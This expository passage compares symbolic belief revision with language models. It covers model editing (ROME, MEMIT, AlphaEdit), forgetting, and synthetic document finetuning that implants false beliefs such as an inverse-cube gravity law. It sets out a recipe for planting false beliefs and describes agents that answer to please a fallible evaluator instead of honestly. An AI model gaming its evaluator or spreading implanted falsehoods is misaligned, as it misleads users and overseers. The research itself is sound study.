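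Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about unfamiliar names. The model had "can't answer" features that were active by default and that a familiar name suppressed. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "basketball", but when asked about an invented person, it said it did not know. When the researchers suppressed the "can't answer" features directly, the model made up a sport for the invented person too.

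This arrangement can fail without anyone interfering. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous one that he did not write. Their explanation is that the familiar name switched off the default refusal even though the model did not know the answer. A question about who repainted the Eiffel Tower in a certain year might produce an invented painter in the same way, because the tower is equally familiar.

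The signal is therefore attached to the tower, whereas a truth maintenance system labels whole sentences. It also distinguishes a sentence with no valid support from one that nobody has entered. Rosa suggests that a similar distinction for a network depends on what the network is for. On this view, a network that sorts animals into mammals and non-mammals may be uncertain about bears, but it is not uncertain about where its user lives, even though it has no information about that.

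Whether a model admits ignorance also depends on how developers reward it. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. One answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The other answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. A scoreboard that counts only correct answers would put the first model slightly ahead, which gives developers a reason to train models to guess.

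### Whose claim it is

Cyc could store a guidebook's claim and a novel's claim in separate contexts. A language model is trained on both books together, which raises the question of whose opinion its output reflects when it states that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Hase and colleagues give three answers.

The model might be a *simulator* of many authors. The researcher Jacob Andreas holds that a language model has no beliefs of its own, and that "beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". If so, the question "What does the model believe?" has no single answer. A prompt in the style of a guidebook makes the model imitate a guidebook writer, while one in the style of the novel makes it imitate somebody who thinks the tower is in Rome.

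A trained model might be a *believer*. After the first stage of training, developers reward a model for true and consistent answers, regardless of who wrote the source texts. The philosopher Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argue that this is enough for the model to have beliefs of its own. It might also be a *database*, which isn't meant to store only truths. If a database contained both "in Paris" and "in Rome" for the same object, the fault would lie with the people who filled it, and nobody would expect the database to resolve the contradiction. Hase and colleagues think nobody yet knows how far training moves a model towards being a believer.

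Gurnee and colleagues instructed Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 characters, such as a cynic or a poet, and used the Jacobian lens to read the hidden state at the token that opens its reply. "Fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high among the words the lens returned. Neither ranked high when the model spoke as Claude, or in the same model before its later training. Later training seems to have given the model a default speaker and a way to mark departures from it, which a pure simulator would lack. The reading alone does not show that the model uses this mark to keep the character's claims apart from its own. The mark also applies to the reply as a whole, whereas a truth maintenance system or Cyc would mark each sentence.

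Models may also learn something about the reliability of sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), cited by Hase and colleagues, found that during further training, models sometimes learned more from data that had proved more useful for predicting other data. This resembles trusting a reliable source. But models that answer questions from documents often rely on poor signs of trustworthiness.

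Keeping track of other people's claims is a related skill, and it is easier to test from outside. Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact*, started from a thousand sentences in ten subjects, half of them true and half false. They put each one into thirteen kinds of question, which makes 13,000 in all, and gave them to 24 models. With the tower as the subject, one kind would be:

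- I believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Do I believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome?

The right answer is yes, since the question is about the speaker's belief. GPT-4o was 98.2% accurate on such questions when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did much better when the false belief belonged to somebody else:

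| | "I believe ..." (false) | "James believes ..." (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 52.5% | 79% |
| Models from GPT-4o (May 2024) onwards | 62.6% | 95% |

The gap suggests that the models could represent a false belief as somebody's belief. A likely reason for the failures is that developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, so the model says where the tower is instead of where the user believes it is. This still mixes up two labels, and a doctor or lawyer who needed to record what a client believed would record the wrong thing. The results describe models from 2025 and earlier, which companies have since replaced several times.

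### Training a model to report what it believes

If reading the label from outside is so difficult, developers might train the model to report it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on this approach. They define an answer as *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it is the answer that the agent considers most probable. With Y for the fact in question, and "observations" for everything the agent can see:

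```
the answer y is honest if, for every alternative z,
    P_agent(Y = y | observations)  ≥  P_agent(Y = z | observations)
```

A referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report makes an honest call that is false. For an agent with enough ability and information, honest answers and true answers coincide, so rewarding true answers looks like a sensible way to train honesty.

Developers can reward only what they can check. Suppose they check answers about buildings against a guidebook that is right about every building in the training questions. An honest agent, which gives its own best guess, would earn full marks, and so would an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the guidebook would confirm. Now suppose engineers move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and both agents see a photograph of it there. The honest agent answers "Rome", but the simulator answers "Paris" because the guidebook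 still lists the tower there.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases:

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. A guidebook that always misplaced buildings near a border would be enough. Random misprints need not be, because the agent cannot learn to exploit them.
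2. If the evaluator is perfect during training but would make mistakes in some other situation, a training method that has no preference among equally capable agents may produce the simulator.

The proofs assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables and use the same words for them. They also assume that the agent is right about whatever it observes directly and that each question is about the value of one variable. The first result further assumes that the agent's answers affect the world only through its reward. Real models do not perform optimally under all conditions, so the results describe an idealized agent.

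The second result shows that training may produce a simulator, but it gives no probability, and real training methods are more likely to produce some networks than others that score equally well. The result also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. But that feedback is only as good as the probe. A probe trained on human labels faces a version of the same ambiguity, since "true" and "what the labellers would call true" coincide on every statement they labelled correctly.

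### What supports a claim

A justification in a truth maintenance system records that "in France" depends on "in Paris" and "Paris is in France". This kind of support is the hardest label to recover from a network, partly because it is a relation between claims. Training a probe for "held true" requires examples of true and false statements, but training one for support would require examples where somebody already knew which of the network's claims depended on which others.

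Asking the model does not settle the matter, because its account of its own processing can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Dehaene and colleagues compare such cases to those of people who sincerely give fictitious accounts of their own mental processes.

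While Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence with instructions to work out 3² − 2 in its head, the Jacobian lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, which suggests that the model used nine to reach seven. Interventions can reveal some of the connections between representations and outputs. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its hidden states. When asked for the currency used before the euro, the model changed its answer from "peseta" to "franc", so the answer must have depended on the replaced representation. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so that ability relied on something else.

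This is the kind of evidence that the reason log Chalmers proposed would need, and it shows what influenced a single answer. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in a hidden state could show whether the model inferred the tower's country from its city for that answer. It would not show whether the weights also store "the tower is in France" as a separate fact, or which texts taught the model either fact. A truth maintenance system that withdraws "the tower is in Paris" can look up which conclusions to withdraw with it, but someone who edits the same fact in a network has no such list.

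## Editing or deleting one fact in the weights

A programmer can change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome in a knowledge base by rewriting one line. The nearest equivalent for a language model is *model editing*, a small, targeted change to the weights. Meng and colleagues used the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to make the same change in GPT-J. ROME changes the second matrix of one feed-forward layer so that the tower's key retrieves a value for "Rome" instead of "Paris".

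### Moving the tower with ROME

The edit has three steps:

1. *Find the key.* The experimenter has the model generate 50 short random texts, puts "Eiffel Tower" after each one, and records the layer's hidden-unit activations at "Tower". Their average is the key, k.
2. *Find the value.* Gradient descent searches for an output of the layer, v, that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". A second term in the loss penalises any change in how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. No weights change in this step.
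3. *Change the matrix.* The new matrix must return exactly v for the key k, and must otherwise disturb what the layer stores as little as possible:

```
new W  =  W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ
Λ      =  (v − W k) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k)
```

The term v − Wk is the difference between the value the experimenter wants and the one the matrix returns now. C is the sum of each key's outer product with itself, taken over all the layer's keys, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The change is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column of numbers and one row.

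C protects the other facts. Suppose that the tower has the key (1, 0), the Louvre has the key (0.6, 0.8), and both return Paris, (1, 0). Rome is (0, 1). The example compares ROME with a simpler change that leaves C out:

```
Before         | 1    0.5  |     tower → (1, 0)     Louvre → (1, 0)
               | 0    0    |

Without C      | 0    0.5  |     tower → (0, 1)     Louvre → (0.4, 0.6)
               | 1    0    |

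ROME           | 0    1.25 |     tower → (0, 1)     Louvre → (1, 0)
               | 1   −0.75 |
```

Both changes set the tower's location to Rome, but the simpler one also sets the Louvre's location to Rome because the two keys overlap. ROME's change runs along (1, −0.75), which has no overlap with the Louvre's key. If a third building in Paris had the key (0.8, 0.6), no direction in two dimensions could avoid both the Louvre's key and the new one, and ROME would use the direction with the smallest total squared disturbance.

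The edit to GPT-J also changed its responses to prompts that did not repeat the edited sentence. Given a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the model treated the tower as being in Rome, and it listed places in Rome as nearby sights. The forum post *But is it really in Rome* quotes an edited model placing the tower "right across from St Peter's Basilica", a detail the model added, since the edit specified only a city. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models will generate plausible new facts with no basis in evidence.

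For a larger test, they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rewordings and related subjects. The last column below shows how often the model still preferred the old answer for neighbouring subjects, such as other things in Paris. The results are for GPT-2 XL:

| | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary finetuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
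| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The first two columns count an edit as successful whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. After ROME's edits, the new answer led by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 on rewordings. Like most tests of editing, CounterFact replaces true answers with false ones. Hase and colleagues point out that success on such a test is weak evidence of how well a method corrects mistakes, and that earlier work found correcting mistakes harder than inserting falsehoods.

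### Thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands at once. ROME insists that the key return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error over new and old facts together, a contrast that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) uses to treat the two as versions of one method. With K₁ for the new keys and M₁ for the values they should return, the change to one layer is:

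```
Δ  =  (M₁ − W K₁) K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹
```

C₀ stands for everything the layer already stores, and the experimenter chooses its weight. A heavier weight protects old facts better but makes the layer store new ones less reliably. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. The first layer supplies a sixth of the required change, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest.

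After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before editing. When ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row instead, the model gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

A MEMIT batch must not contain requests that place the same building in two cities. A program can check for such conflicts because each request is an explicit subject, relation and object. There is no comparable way to check the requests against what the network already stores.

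Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to guarantee that old facts survive. They collected keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and allowed only changes along directions that have no overlap with any of them, called the *null space*. If P is the operation that removes every other direction from a change, and K₀ holds the protected keys, then:

```
(W + ΔP) K₀  =  W K₀
```

In the small example, protecting the Louvre leaves only the direction (1, −0.75), the one ROME used. Protecting the third building as well leaves no direction, so AlphaEdit could not change the tower's location. Real layers have many more directions, but few have exactly zero overlap with 100,000 keys. Fang and colleagues therefore treated very small overlaps as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate.

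After 2,000 successive edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But its score for neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The proof that AlphaEdit preserves other facts covers only the sampled keys, so facts outside the sample can change, including those most similar to the edited ones.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's main editing scores and then extended the test to 10,000 edits. Performance held steady up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and made them less likely to refuse unsafe requests. AlphaEdit worked less consistently on newer models.

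*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that a model given repeated ROME or MEMIT edits slowly loses earlier edits and unrelated facts, then fails altogether. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the failure to accumulated damage to the dominant directions of the weight matrices, on which general abilities depend. In the medical tests of *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Llama models scored zero on general-knowledge questions and school mathematics after successive MEMIT edits.

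Newer methods keep working through more edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) stores edits in a separate memory module and reports tests with up to 15,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines methods that reached 20,000 edits using a step called lifelong normalization, which keeps successive updates small and limits interference between them. Performance collapsed immediately when that step was removed. With the step in place, early edits could make later ones more stable.

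Making edits one after another may be a bigger difficulty than the total number of facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that editing in one batch still works at 10,000 edits, where leading sequential methods fall far behind. It proposes a sequential method whose result after each step is identical to that of a single batch containing all the edits so far, so learning facts one at a time would no longer give worse results. A knowledge base doesn't have this problem because rewriting one line leaves the others unchanged.

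### Ripple effects

When the tower moves to Rome, its country should change and its building material should not. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, turned this requirement into six tests, which look like this for the tower:

| Test | What the edited model should say |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The tower is in Italy. |
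| Composition with facts about the new city | The mayor of the tower's city is the mayor of Rome. |
| Composition with facts that lead to the tower | Gustave Eiffel's best-known building is in Rome. |
| Other names | La tour Eiffel is in Rome. |
| Preservation | If an edit adds a designer, the tower keeps the designers it had. |
| Other properties | The tower is made of iron. |

The benchmark has 4,000 edits with about 19 to 27 questions each. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model had already shown the relevant knowledge. A low score therefore could not come from a failed edit or from a lack of that knowledge.

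The editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. They scored at least 86.8% on other names in every setting. But in GPT-2 XL, ROME scored only 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of composition. It also scored 37.6% on other properties, so editing the tower's location could easily have damaged the model's answer about iron.

Facts about popular subjects were harder to edit. When ROME was used on GPT-J, logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more connected facts to update, which would make the Eiffel Tower a difficult case.

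When a symbolic system fails to propagate a change, it usually keeps the old conclusion, like the stale "in France". Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models and found that the model gave the old answer in only 20% to 27% of them, so checking only for old answers would miss most of these failures. In the rest, the model gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text, or called the answer unknown.

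The models did better when the new fact was given in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", than when their weights were edited. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, prompting scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. The model could evidently work out many of the fact's consequences, but the edit did not store the fact in a form that let it do so.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) offers an explanation for the similar failures after finetuning. On its account, finetuning stores a fact as an answer to output, whereas a second step of reasoning needs the answer represented as an entity. A model could learn to output "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" without producing the internal pattern for Rome that its later layers use to look up Italy. ROME might have the same problem, since it chooses its value to make the model output "Rome".

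*RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance after editing falls as the number of reasoning steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) still calls logical generalisation the most challenging kind of ripple effect. It uses explicit logical rules to propagate edits, so a symbolic procedure makes the inferences that the edit alone does not produce.

The benchmark covers only facts within two steps of the edit, so even a perfect score would leave most of a model's knowledge unchecked. For example, it does not test whether editing the model's answer for the capital of France also changes its answer for the population of Poland.

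### A comparison with an ideal reasoner

Most consequences of a new fact are only probable. If a person turns out to have studied architecture, for example, she is more likely to be an architect. Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate exactly how much such beliefs should change.

They took people, places and other subjects from the database Wikidata and defined five dependencies, such as occupation depending on place of education. They then generated 204 million tokens of text about 100,000 true facts. Some sentences were false, but the true answer to each question always appeared most often. The text also contained sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and sentences declaring claims true or false.

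Two learners received this text. One was a transformer with 83 million weights, which memorised over 90% of the facts. The other was an ideal Bayesian agent that counted sentences. Applied to the tower, its calculation would be:

```
credence in a city         =  (1 + sentences naming it) / (total of the same sum over all cities)
credence in a consequence  =  sum over cities of  P(consequence | city) × credence in the city
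```

Suppose Paris and Rome are the only candidates, and that eight sentences put the tower in Paris and two in Rome. The agent's credence in Rome is 3/12, or 0.25. If 90% of buildings in Rome have signs in Italian and 5% of those in Paris do, its credence that the tower has Italian signs is about 0.26.

Hase and colleagues treated an edit as a number of extra sentences, either 1,000 or the fewest that would raise the credence to 0.95, which is 168 in this example. The credence in Italian signs then rises to about 0.86. An ideal reasoner would therefore change its answer about the signs even though the edit didn't mention them.

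To edit the transformer, Hase and colleagues used a form of finetuning called LoRA, which trains a small added matrix and leaves the original weights fixed. They gave the addition a rank of one and applied it to the second matrix of the feed-forward layers, the kind of matrix that ROME changes. They cite other work that found this approach competitive with ROME. The scores below show how often the model's answer matched the agent's across 5,000 test cases, and in the subset where the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question:

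| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All edits: edited prompt | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| All edits: related fact | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Related answer should change: edited prompt | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Related answer should change: related fact | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The last row shows that when an edit changed the right answers about related facts, the model almost never gave the new answers. It does not show that the model forgot those facts. One edit, for example, changed where a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation in the artificial world from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the inference. The edits were specific, in that they hardly affected answers about other subjects.

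The edit also did not carry over to statements that the new claim was true. The model learned to complete "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new university, but it did not treat the same sentence with "is true" at the end as correct. The edit was not the only cause. The model had assigned inconsistent probabilities to logically related sentences before the edit, and seemed never to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" meant.

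Hase and colleagues caution that a larger model, with better basic logic, might do better. Their experiment is strong evidence that a network can store a fact and its dependencies, yet fail to update the consequences when the fact is changed. It is weaker evidence about today's leading models, which are much larger and trained far more on reasoning.

### Problems that symbolic systems share

An edit may also fail because it is unclear what would count as success. Hase and colleagues describe twelve open problems with model editing, several of which apply to any system that revises beliefs.

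One problem is that new information can be consistent with many possible worlds. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, Canadian, or from some other country. Learning that the Eiffel Tower is not in Paris likewise doesn't establish where it is. Symbolic systems need an entrenchment ordering or a prior to choose between such possibilities, but they can also leave the location open by storing only "not in Paris". ROME needs a particular value to write into the matrix, so whoever makes the edit has to specify a city or some other continuation.

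When an edited model draws a surprising conclusion, it may have reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned well from unusual background beliefs. Symbolic systems depend on background beliefs just as much, but a person can read the ones they store.

Changing a central belief would be a good test of an editing method, but the hardest edits are also the hardest to evaluate. If a model were edited so that the moon is made of cheese, for example, nobody can say, even using a symbolic theory, whether the Apollo astronauts would then have brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

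Editing requests usually don't include a source or context. A request might consist only of "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no indication of who says so or why. AGM has the same limitation, but Cyc and truth maintenance systems can store where a claim came from. The source matters because developers may want a model to accept their corrections but resist those of an untrustworthy user, and the two can't be told apart without it.

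The lack of a learned update mechanism is specific to networks. A language model learns from a fixed body of text, and later training uses a fixed set of human judgements. Neither requires the model to revise old beliefs as the world changes. Hase and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect a few steps of gradient descent on "Rome" to set off rational revision. A symbolic system revises its beliefs because someone wrote a procedure for it. The success of "Imagine that" suggests language models can do something similar with claims in their input, but changing the weights does not reliably trigger such revision.

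### Undoing an edit and deleting a fact

Someone who saves the weight changes from an edit can undo it by subtracting them, apart from rounding errors. If other edits followed, removing the first also shifts their results wherever the keys overlap, because they were calculated with the first edit in place. A truth maintenance system avoids this because withdrawing one premise does not alter the others.

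Undoing an edit is harder without a copy of the original weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME leaves a recognisable trace in the matrix, which can help identify the edited layer and the kind of fact involved. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses the harder problem of reversing chosen edits while keeping the rest.

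Deletion, or *unlearning*, is the counterpart of AGM's contraction, which gives up a belief without putting another in its place. Developers want it for purposes such as removing private information. A network has no obvious equivalent of an absent belief, as the earlier associative memory with the tower and the Colosseum shows. Subtracting exactly what the tower's fact contributed leaves:

```
W  =  | 0     0   |          tower's key (1, 0)  →  (0, 0.6)
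      | 0.6   0.8 |
```

The remaining 0.6 comes from the overlap with the Colosseum's key. If the network always names the city with the highest score, it now places the tower in Rome, although nobody stored that association. A truth maintenance system would label the claim OUT and return no city.

A network that stops giving an answer may still contain the information. For example, a model that has learned to decline questions about the tower's location may still encode that location. Edits that replace a fact may also suppress the old fact rather than erase it. ROME changes only one layer, so it may override what the other layers contribute without removing it. In some of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, the edited model still gave the old answers to related questions. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) tests for suppression more directly by trying to restore an edited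 model's original answers without changing its weights. Where that succeeds, the edit cannot have removed everything that pointed to the old answer.

This evidence concerns replacing a fact, and a method designed to delete one might remove more. A fair test of such a method would compare the edited model with a second model trained on the same text with the fact left out. Even the second model might answer "Paris" if its training text included the facts that the tower stands on the Champ de Mars and that the Champ de Mars is in Paris, so a correct answer after deletion does not prove that the original fact survived.

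Contraction is stricter because the deleted belief must no longer follow from the remaining ones. A developer would therefore also have to weaken the model's belief about the Champ de Mars or its belief about where the tower stands. In a symbolic system, complete justifications would list the beliefs that could be weakened, but in a network the developer has to guess which other beliefs support the deleted one.

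## Teaching a network new facts by further training

ROME and its successors calculate a change to chosen weights. A developer can instead add knowledge by training the network on more text, which is how it got its existing knowledge. Given enough text that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, gradient descent will adjust the weights until the network predicts that text well. But the same weights hold everything else the network has learned, and the loss on the new text does not measure whether the old answers are still right.

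### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on new facts can make it forget old ones, as Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989. They trained a small network on sums that involve adding one and, once it had learned those, on sums that involve adding two. Unlike a child, who would still know the first set after learning the second, the network started to lose the first set almost as soon as the new training began. Researchers call this sudden loss *catastrophic interference* or *catastrophic forgetting*.

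James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly showed in 1995 that the order of training examples affects whether a network keeps what it already knows. Their network had learned about a few plants, birds and fish, including that robins fly and salmon swim. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and does not fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly, but its knowledge of other animals suffered. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, but it kept its earlier knowledge.

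A much simpler network shows why. Suppose it scores whether a bird can fly by adding two weights, one that all birds share and one that belongs to that bird alone. Nine ordinary birds should score 1, and the penguin should score 0. If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent leads to these values:

| Training | Shared weight | Each ordinary bird's own weight | Penguin's own weight | Ordinary birds' score | Penguin's score |
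|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary birds | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The same, then the penguin alone | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| The same, then all ten birds mixed | 0.82 | 0.18 | −0.82 | 1.00 | 0 |

Training repeatedly on the penguin alone splits the correction equally between the shared weight and the penguin's own weight. The other nine birds' scores fall by almost half, although none of the new examples involve them. When training mixes the penguin with the other birds, lowering the shared weight makes the robin's score wrong, and the next robin example raises the weight again. Most of the correction therefore ends up in the penguin's own weight. In a truth maintenance system, a programmer would list the penguin as an exception, and the conclusion about the robin would stay the same whatever order the facts arrived in.

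McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly used such results to explain why the brain has two memory systems. In their account, known as *complementary learning systems*, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, in patterns that overlap very little, while the neocortex learns slowly, in overlapping patterns that capture what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus then replays recent experiences, partly during sleep, so that the neocortex can learn them gradually, mixed in with other experiences. The account fits the observation that damage to the hippocampus often destroys recent memories but spares old ones.

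### Protecting what the network already knows

The engineering counterpart of mixed training is *replay*, which adds old examples, or a stand-in for them, to the new ones. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on about 10,000 documents containing a false claim and a similar number of ordinary texts. The model's score went from 0.70 to 0.67 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and from 0.43 to 0.49 on a set of hard science questions. Both differences are within the margin of error. Penman did not report a run without the ordinary texts, so these scores don't show how much of the retention came from replay.

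Another approach imitates the hippocampus's separate patterns. A *memory layer* is a large table of keys and values in which each input activates only a few entries, or slots. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes a method that looks for slots that a new fact activates strongly but that earlier training text seldom used. It updates only those slots and leaves the rest of the network alone. The experimenters taught models new facts in three ways, then tested them on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions:

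| Method | Drop in score on the old questions |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 89% |
| LoRA, which trains small added matrices | 71% |
| Updating selected memory slots | 11% |

Updating only the selected slots taught the model the new facts as well as the other methods did. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models built without them. Its sparse updates caused little forgetting, whereas training all the weights taught the model little and badly damaged its performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One of the paper's two scoring rules for choosing slots protected old knowledge better than the other when the new data gave only a weak signal.

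Updating a few slots is more like adding a line to a knowledge base than updating every weight is. But a slot need not correspond to a sentence, and learning a later fact may require changing the same slot.

### Writing documents for a fact that is not true

Keeping old knowledge is only part of the task, since the network also has to learn the new fact in a usable form. Training on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" ten thousand times would teach a model to produce that sentence. As Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies suggested, it might not teach the model to answer questions about the tower. *Synthetic document finetuning* therefore uses a language model to write thousands of different documents that all presuppose the new claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a procedure with five steps:

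1. *Describe the world.* The experimenter prepares a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. For the tower, it might say that Gustave Eiffel built it for an exhibition in Rome, and what visitors to the Champ de Mars see instead.
2. *Plan the documents.* A language model lists types of document, such as news reports and textbooks, and then specific ideas for each type.
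3. *Write and revise.* The model writes each document, criticises it and rewrites it.
4. *Add a tag and ordinary text.* Each document begins with the same short tag, which the training loss ignores. The experimenter adds an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. *Train.* The network learns to predict the next token of all this text, as in its original training.

The experimenter can use the universe context to specify what else would change if a fact were different, which a one-line edit leaves open. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, a year on Earth might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same. Once the experimenter decides which, the documents will agree with one another.

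The fourth step makes the trained model less likely to mention the new claim in answers on other subjects, which it tended to do without the tag and the web pages. The tag signals when to write about the claim, so the network can learn the claim without learning to bring it up everywhere.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens for one claim. The model typically came to believe the claim with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. They varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved its answers about the claim's consequences. Documents that stated the claim clearly and agreed with the universe context also worked better, while how realistic they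 looked mattered much less.

### How deeply the network believes it

Slocum and colleagues define *belief depth* as how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They look for three things: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives scrutiny, and whether the model represents it internally as it represents true statements. They tested 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

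| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. |
| Before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022. |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

"The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would probably count as egregious. The main experiments implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B by document training, by AlphaEdit (the weight-editing method designed to protect old facts) and by prompting. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (text that sets up a conversation) for each claim, and the experimenters used the most effective one.

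To test *generality*, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and document training both did well on such tasks, except with egregious claims. One model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

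AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because the method takes a subject, an old object and a new one, and the experimenters had to break each universe context into sentences of that form. Short sentences lost the connection between facts, and long ones gave the method a noisy key. Adding more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help. AlphaEdit might do better on a simple fact such as "the tower is in Rome" than on a story about a committee's vote.

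The *robustness* tests showed a difference between prompting and document training. In one, the experimenters told the model that someone had trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second language model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. A model that was not trained on the documents but was told to pretend that a claim was true answered simple questions well, but stopped pretending when it had to examine its reasoning, so document training evidently does something other than teach a model to pretend.

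Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer it wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning may not reward a model for questioning its settled beliefs, in which case later models might behave differently.

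Models did not consistently treat egregiously false claims as true. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. A symbolic system could do something similar only if it stored the false law and the true one in different contexts, and a user could then look up which context each answer came from.

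Two kinds of probe tested the model's internal representation of the claims. The experimenters trained the first to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. After document training or prompting, it usually classed the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompted models stopped asserting the same claims under pressure, so this result alone can't establish that a model holds a lasting belief.

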